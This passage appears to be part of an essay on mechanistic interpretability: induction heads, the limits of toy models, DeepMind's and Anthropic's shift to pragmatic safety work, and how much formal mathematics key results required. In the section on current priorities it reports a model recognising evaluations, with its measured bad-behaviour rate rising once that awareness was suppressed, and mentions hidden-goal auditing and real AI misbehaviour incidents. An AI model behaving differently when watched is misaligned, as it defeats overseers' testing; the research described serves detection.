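*In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) looks for induction heads in larger models and explores the hypothesis that they are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. It also reports that early in training, models with at least two layers suddenly got better at in-context learning, and induction heads formed at the same time.

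"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports causal evidence for small attention-only models, where removing induction heads reduced in-context learning. Its evidence for large models with neuron layers is mostly correlational. The existence of induction heads in large models is therefore better established than the claim that they account for most of those models' in-context learning. Some induction heads in larger models also do more than literal copying, such as matching a phrase with its translation.

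Induction heads also differ from the toy cases in earlier sections because they appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Those two-layer models were tiny, but they had the same prediction task as large language models. A network trained on synthetic features or a table of sums can learn something that is useful only for its artificial task.

### Do toy problems select for clean answers?

Researchers tend to choose toy problems they expect to solve. Modular addition has a neat description in terms of waves, and a paper on a task without one would probably have become less famous. Stephen Casper made a similar criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), arguing that the field relied too heavily on toy problems and hand-picked examples, and that researchers should judge methods by how useful they are for practical tasks.

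Researchers can also select which networks to explain after training them. Zhong and colleagues' account of the Clock and the Pizza covers only networks with clean circles, which were a minority by their strict criterion. If messy solutions are common even in toy networks, the published examples make networks look easier to understand than they are.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, raises a similar concern. The team doesn't count toy models or tiny language models as "robustly useful settings" because they are so artificial, and so far from the most capable models, that researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team accepts that great projects are possible with them, but expects such projects to make a stronger case for their relevance.

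The main defence of toy models is that researchers already know the right answers. If a new method finds plausible features in a language model, we can't tell how many it missed or invented, because we don't know the true features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could show that sparse autoencoders had learned wrong directions only because they had generated the data from a known dictionary. Olah and colleagues propose using toy networks to test methods of finding interference weights that take little compute, before anyone relies on those methods in large models.

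Small networks also make mistakes easier to find. For example, the apparent success of compressed computation came from a detail of the architecture, which would have been much harder to discover in a large language model.

Researchers can also check methods on large models. Olah and colleagues point out that even computationally demanding definitions of interference weights are feasible for a small sample of connections in a large model, which would give a standard for comparison. Another option is to train a language model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. The researchers who trained the model know what they trained into it, but not how the model represents it. Some claims also imply predictions that can be tested directly. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make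 the model comply.

A toy model can provide a complete description of the correct mechanism, which none of these alternatives does. But a method's success on a toy model is weak evidence that it will work on a language model, which may contain kinds of structure that the toy lacks. Failure is usually more informative, because if a method can't recover a simple known structure, we would need a good reason to expect it to work on a complicated unknown one.

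### What the leading teams work on now

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from the goal of reverse engineering whole networks. Google DeepMind's team writes that it was disappointed by progress towards that goal, both its own and the field's. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety, measures progress on concrete tasks with objective results, and recommends trying the simplest methods first.

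The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour. The measured rate was zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found the direction by comparing just two prompts, and it worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders. This use of a single direction fits the linear representation hypothesis, but it didn't require a theory of superposition or a full account of the model's features.

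The post still takes the subjects of toy-model research seriously. It lists superposition, especially across layers, among the reasons that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. For the case where future AI systems turn out to be very different from language models, it suggests prioritising topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition in representation and in computation.

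Neel Nanda, who leads the team and worked out the modular addition algorithm, had already become more pessimistic about the original aims of mechanistic interpretability. In 2025 he told Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, and that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

A year after Google DeepMind, Anthropic described a similar change. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

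One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor them by reading what they write. Another is that AI systems have behaved badly in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and Anthropic wants to know why. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues to work on the basic science of how models think and generalise.

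The team's recent technical work includes the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses calculus to measure how activations affect later layers, then averages the results into one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds the steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. This version groups similar activations before averaging and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The method is mathematical, but the researchers developed and tested it directly on language models.

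Interest in the more ambitious approach continues. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay on understanding networks neuron by neuron. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current approaches, each with its own trade-offs.

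Some researchers think the pragmatic turn is a mistake. One argues in a comment on Google DeepMind's post that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important scientific breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. The Google DeepMind team agrees that undirected basic research might produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it. But the team expects that too many researchers will choose such work because it appeals to them, and recommends that they check after about two weeks whether an idea is leading anywhere.

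## Which contributions depended on formal mathematical training?

Researchers who choose basic theory have to decide how much mathematics to learn first. What mathematics each result required, who supplied it, and whether the mathematics came before or after the experiments are a better test of whether formal training was needed than credentials are. Some of the people behind the main results have mathematics degrees or work in mathematics departments, but this doesn't show that they needed the training. The most direct evidence would be someone without formal training reaching the same result, but such cases are rare.

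The answer also depends on what counts as mathematics. Analysing the weights of a small network requires only undergraduate linear algebra and some calculus and probability, which people can learn from a textbook. Knowing a specialised branch, such as representation theory, helps a researcher recognise a problem that mathematicians have already solved. Learning to prove new theorems usually takes years of practice.

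| Result | Hardest mathematics it needed | When the mathematics came in |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition | Calculus and linear algebra | Alongside the experiments |
| Sparse autoencoders | Knowing about sparse coding | Method before the experiments, most theorems after |
| Algorithm for modular addition | Trigonometry and Fourier transforms | After a look at the weights |
| Algorithm for permutations | Representation theory | Before the main experiments |
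| Constructions for computing many ANDs | New proofs with standard tools from probability | Before the experiments |
| Lower bounds on the number of neurons | New proofs from theoretical computer science | Independently of experiments |
| Recovery theorems for frames | New proofs from frame theory | After the 2022 experiments |

### A toy model from someone without a degree

Chris Olah, who suggested the model behind the 2022 experiments on superposition, never finished an undergraduate degree. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explains that he left university early to support someone he knew through a criminal trial. A Thiel Fellowship then funded him to work on his own projects for two years. He learned about neural networks in seminars given by Michael Nielsen, who treated him much like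 a graduate student for six months to a year, and he went on to a two-year internship at Google. This gave him something like research training, but in machine learning rather than mathematics.

For the 2022 work, Nelson Elhage ran the basic experiments. Martin Wattenberg introduced the method of comparing the exact losses of particular weights, and Jared Kaplan suggested splitting the loss by the number of active features. Nicholas Schiefer and Dawn Drain clarified the link with compressed sensing. Olah's case is good evidence that someone without a degree can choose the right model to study. It is weaker evidence that such a person can do the calculations, because several people shared that work, although most of these calculations need only calculus and linear algebra.

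Neel Nanda, a mathematics graduate, says in his interview with The Inside View that he would probably have predicted that such an artificial setup wouldn't work. He credits Olah with better judgement about the choice of model.

Specialised knowledge helped to explain one of the team's observations. The researchers had noticed that when features pack efficiently, the fractions of a dimension they occupy add up to d. After publication, Fred Zhang, a PhD student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, connected this to *leverage scores*, a standard tool in numerical linear algebra. The leverage score of feature i is

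τᵢ = Wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wᵢ

If the directions span the space, the scores add up to d, because their sum is the trace of (WWᵀ)⁻¹WWᵀ, and that product is the d-by-d identity matrix. When the directions also cover the space evenly, each score equals the feature's fraction of a dimension. For three unit-length directions at 120 degrees, WWᵀ is 3/2 times the identity, so each score is 2/3 and the total is 2. These steps are undergraduate algebra, but Zhang could make the connection because he already knew about leverage scores.

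Olah argues that this kind of knowledge is harder to acquire than it needs to be. He says people have to learn a lot before they can contribute to a research field, and mathematics is a striking example. He thinks this often takes a long time because of poor explanations, bad notation and badly chosen definitions, which he calls *research debt*. If he is right, better teaching material could replace some formal training. Still, he tells almost everyone who asks him about skipping university to go, because working alone takes unusual self-discipline.

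Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also started from knowledge of an existing method rather than a new theorem. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge generated synthetic data from known features and trained an SAE on it with an l1 penalty. The SAE learned features almost identical to the true ones. The researchers had no proof that this would happen, and their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

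### Modular addition by exploration

Nanda graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in about 2020, so we can't infer from his work on modular addition what someone without that training would have found, but we can see how he used it. In an interview with The Inside View, he says that he didn't expect Fourier transforms or trigonometric identities, and that he found the algorithm by exploring the network's weights. He describes testing hypotheses and trying to break them, but the most productive approach for him has been to plot whatever seems interesting when he has no hypothesis.

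He also chose the problem well. When he read the original work on grokking, he saw very small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, which seemed ideal for reverse engineering.

His training probably helped him recognise what he saw. To turn Power and colleagues' circular plot into an algorithm, he needed the idea of rewriting the weights as a combination of waves, a method taught to students of mathematics, physics and engineering. The discovery therefore needed some undergraduate mathematics, but not specialist knowledge or a new theorem.

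### Permutations and a conversation at a party

Nanda's algorithm also covered modular subtraction, multiplication and division, but not the composition of permutations, another task from the work on grokking. He had no idea how networks composed permutations, and raised the puzzle at a party. Chughtai and colleagues credit two people there, Joe Benton and Sam Marks, with seeing the connection to representation theory.

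Marks also contributed the core idea of the algorithm and sent Nanda a first draft after the party. Nanda completed it and showed that a single representation is enough if it gives every element a different matrix. Bilal Chughtai then ran all the experiments and reverse engineered the networks. He did this through MATS, an AI safety research programme in which Nanda was his mentor.

Of all the main results, the analysis of the network trained on permutations most clearly depended on specialised knowledge. A mathematics graduate who had already solved modular addition was stuck without representation theory. The network's table of vectors for the 120 permutations could have used up to 120 independent directions, but it used only 17. Standard software can find that number, but explaining it requires representation theory. The standard representation uses 4-by-4 matrices, which have 16 entries,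 and the sign representation adds one more number.

The theory was less useful for predicting which representations a network would learn. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to favor representations with small matrices, but the networks often learned ones with larger matrices. The networks also tended to learn the standard representation rather than the version multiplied by the sign, which was surprising because the multiplied version performs better for the same total size of weights.

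The account of what the neurons do was also incomplete. In a 2023 interview, Nanda said the team might have misunderstood the algorithm, and that he had heard of a rebuttal but hadn't yet read it. Representation theory gave the researchers a good hypothesis, but only Wu and colleagues' later analysis of individual neurons showed how much of the hypothesis was right.

### Theory before experiment

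In work on computation in superposition, much of the mathematics came before experiments on trained networks. The 2024 constructions for computing every pairwise AND use standard probability bounds and weren't copied from a trained network. When Newgas later trained networks on the same task, the networks learned a different circuit. The theory identified a good problem to study but didn't predict how trained networks would solve it.

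The lower bounds depend more clearly on mathematical training. Adler and Shavit, both theoretical computer scientists, used a kind of counting argument familiar in their field. An experimenter couldn't have reached the same conclusion from failed training runs.

### What the frame theorists added

Ivanitskiy and colleagues all work in mathematics or applied mathematics departments. They took their model from the 2022 experiments and recognised that its feature directions form a *frame*, a set of vectors that spans a space and can have more members than the space has dimensions. Mathematicians have studied frames since the 1950s.

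The formula for the worst-case limit in an equiangular tight frame required formal mathematical training. In the example with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. Recovery fails with four active features if some direction has at least four positive overlaps and three negative ones, because 4/7 + 3/7 = 1. Proving that the limit is three required ruling out the possibility that every direction's overlaps nearly all have the same sign.

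They did this using a known link between these frames and strongly regular graphs, a highly symmetrical type of network studied in combinatorics. The link implies that if we reverse some of the directions so that one chosen direction has only positive overlaps, every other direction has exactly 24 negative overlaps out of 49. If two directions both had very lopsided signs before the reversal, this count would be wrong for one of them. So at most one of the 50 directions can have fewer than 12 positive or fewer than 12 negative overlaps. They think this result about signs may also interest frame theorists who don't work on neural networks.

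A programmer could find the limit for any particular frame by sorting the overlaps, without knowing this theory. Proving a formula for all such frames required specialist knowledge.

### Mathematics that makes an experiment possible

Li and colleagues needed mathematics to simulate about 10¹⁹² features, far too many to store. They prove that, given the stored vector, the readings of the inactive features are independent and normally distributed. The simulation therefore only has to draw the 1,024 active readings and the few most extreme inactive ones, and the time this takes doesn't depend on the number of features.

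They also show how much of their result comes from assuming that features have random directions. Suppose we number the features and store the active ones as a polynomial. If features 2 and 5 are active, the polynomial is

p(y) = (y − 2)²(y − 5)² = y⁴ − 14y³ + 69y² − 140y + 100

and the stored vector is (−14, 69, −140, 100). The value p(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it isn't, so p(i) + p(j) is 0 only when both features are active. For example, p(2) + p(5) = 0, while p(2) + p(3) = 4. Since p(i) is a weighted sum of the stored numbers plus a constant, one threshold unit can compute each AND.

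This construction takes only 2k dimensions, however many features there are. With a million features and 100 active, that is 200 dimensions, compared with more than 20,000 for random directions. The scheme isn't practical, because the coefficients become enormous and small errors would ruin the answer, but it shows that the task itself doesn't require thousands of dimensions. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the example, but the researchers took the construction from lecture notes on polytope geometry, which few interpretability researchers are likely to have read.

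### Does mathematics only explain results afterwards?

In June 2023, about nine months after Nanda and Lieberum published their algorithm, an online post used convolution to explain why Fourier transforms suit modular addition. A commenter compared this to a joke about a mathematics professor who calls a step in a proof trivial, doubts it when a student asks why it is true, and leaves the room for ten minutes before returning to say that it is trivial. The commenter would have been far more impressed if similar reasoning had predicted the algorithm in advance.

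The post's author replied that the post had never called the algorithm trivial, and that theory usually has to start by reacting to experimental results. The author added that, according to Nanda, another researcher had roughly predicted the algorithm. The commenter apologised and agreed that finding the right way to look at a result is a form of progress. Another reader thought the algorithm should have been easy to guess, since teachers already explain modular arithmetic with clocks. This comment was also made after the answer was known, so it is weak evidence that people could have predicted the algorithm.

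The same author had argued more broadly for theory earlier that year in *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*. The essay argues that reliable methods for large models may need a much more general mathematical framework than researchers have now. Rigorous work is slow and engineering practice changes quickly, so mathematicians can end up only adding rigour to known results or building narrow models of them. The author thinks the best applied mathematics goes further, because good abstractions eventually lead to insights and predictions that nobody was looking for.

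The essay's main example is algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. It starts from intuitive ideas, such as a shape having room for a sphere but not for the ball inside it. Making these ideas rigorous takes laborious work, such as defining the boundary of a triangle in a way that respects the order of its corners. This work seems far removed from the original ideas, but it gives mathematicians tools that also work on unfamiliar shapes. The author concludes that early theory of interpretability may not look like a small version of the final problem.

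According to the essay, this work needs experienced researchers who commit to a direction for many years. The essay describes it as unlikely to come from less experienced people on short-term grants, or from industry or universities unprompted. It also acknowledges two weaknesses in the plan: neural networks are built by people, so they may be less suited to mathematical description than the physical world, and the plan can only succeed if powerful AI takes a long time to arrive.

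One reader argued that existing mathematics may be enough, since Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework for transformers used only standard algebra, and that connecting existing theories would be more useful than developing new mathematics. The author answered that a new theorem about familiar objects is also new mathematics. Another reader knew of no rigorous theory of deep learning that had led to significant practical results, despite many attempts, and worried that a successful theory would also help people build more capable AI. The author partly shared the doubts about whether deep learning can be treated mathematically.

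Nanda told The Inside View that people who come to AI safety through theoretical arguments often form elegant hypotheses about toy models and never check them in real language models, which he considers a crucial mistake. The essay's author also wants theory to help with real systems eventually, so the two disagree mainly about how long researchers should follow their mathematical instincts before testing the results.

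An early test of the linear representation hypothesis came from a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers had found that linear classifiers couldn't read from the network's activations whether each square was black or white, which seemed to count against the hypothesis. Olah suggested that the network might instead represent some other set of features linearly. This prediction didn't require a theorem and could easily have failed, but Nanda then found that the network linearly represents whether a piece belongs to the current player or the opponent, which makes sense because the network plays both colours.

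More mathematical theories have since made successful predictions too. Singular learning theory predicted roughly how many training examples it would take for a hexagon to replace a pentagon in a toy model. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* comes closest to answering the commenter's challenge, because its theory predicted which patterns a small network would use for bitwise XOR. Mathematics can therefore do more than explain known results, but these successes are all in small networks, so they don't show whether a long theoretical programme would help with large ones.

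### What changes when AI systems prove theorems

In their October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues say they developed the original ideas and wrote the first draft themselves. They used AI tools to check the mathematics, fill in routine steps of proofs, write code and polish the language. In this case AI saved work for people who already knew what they wanted to prove, so we can't tell from it how far someone without their background could have got.

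AI systems can now also prove research-level theorems, so the ability to write proofs is a less important reason for formal training. This matters most for questions that are already stated precisely. For example, Li and colleagues leave open whether a network that must avoid all errors could use fewer dimensions if each unit adapted its weights to the exact directions of its own features. An AI system could start work on this question now because the terms are already defined.

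Many questions in interpretability aren't yet precise enough to prove or disprove. Before anyone can prove that language models compute in superposition, they have to decide what counts as a feature and how much error to allow. Ivanitskiy and colleagues made similar choices for their much simpler model, such as requiring every feature to be 0 or 1. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from such assumptions, but not that the assumptions suit a language model, where features vary in strength. AI systems can help choose the assumptions too, but someone still has to check those assumptions against the model.

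AI could also supply some of the specialised knowledge that researchers now get from colleagues. Nanda needed a chance conversation to connect permutations with representation theory. Today, a researcher could describe the task and the 17 directions to an AI system and ask what might explain them. The mathematics is in textbooks, so the system would have a good chance of suggesting the right branch. The researcher would still have to test the suggestion carefully, since the first account of the permutation networks passed several tests but was incomplete.

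Faster proofs also weaken the objection that rigorous mathematics is too slow for dedicated theory to keep up with engineering. A programme that seemed to need many years in 2023 might now take much less time. It is less clear how well AI systems can decide which abstractions are worth building. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* describes that decision as partly a matter of taste.

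Nanda's warning becomes more important if proofs are easy to produce, because researchers can then prove many correct theorems about toy models without checking whether any of them describe trained networks. Checking this takes experimental skills that a mathematics degree doesn't necessarily teach. For example, Bhagat and colleagues had to find a small architectural detail to explain why a network only seemed to compute in superposition.

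Researchers who rely on AI for proofs also need enough mathematics to understand what the theorems mean. Working through small cases can help. Someone who has never heard of leverage scores can calculate them for three directions in the plane, see that they add up to 2, and then try thousands of random matrices on a computer. They can also add a copy of one direction and see that the individual scores change while the total stays at 2.
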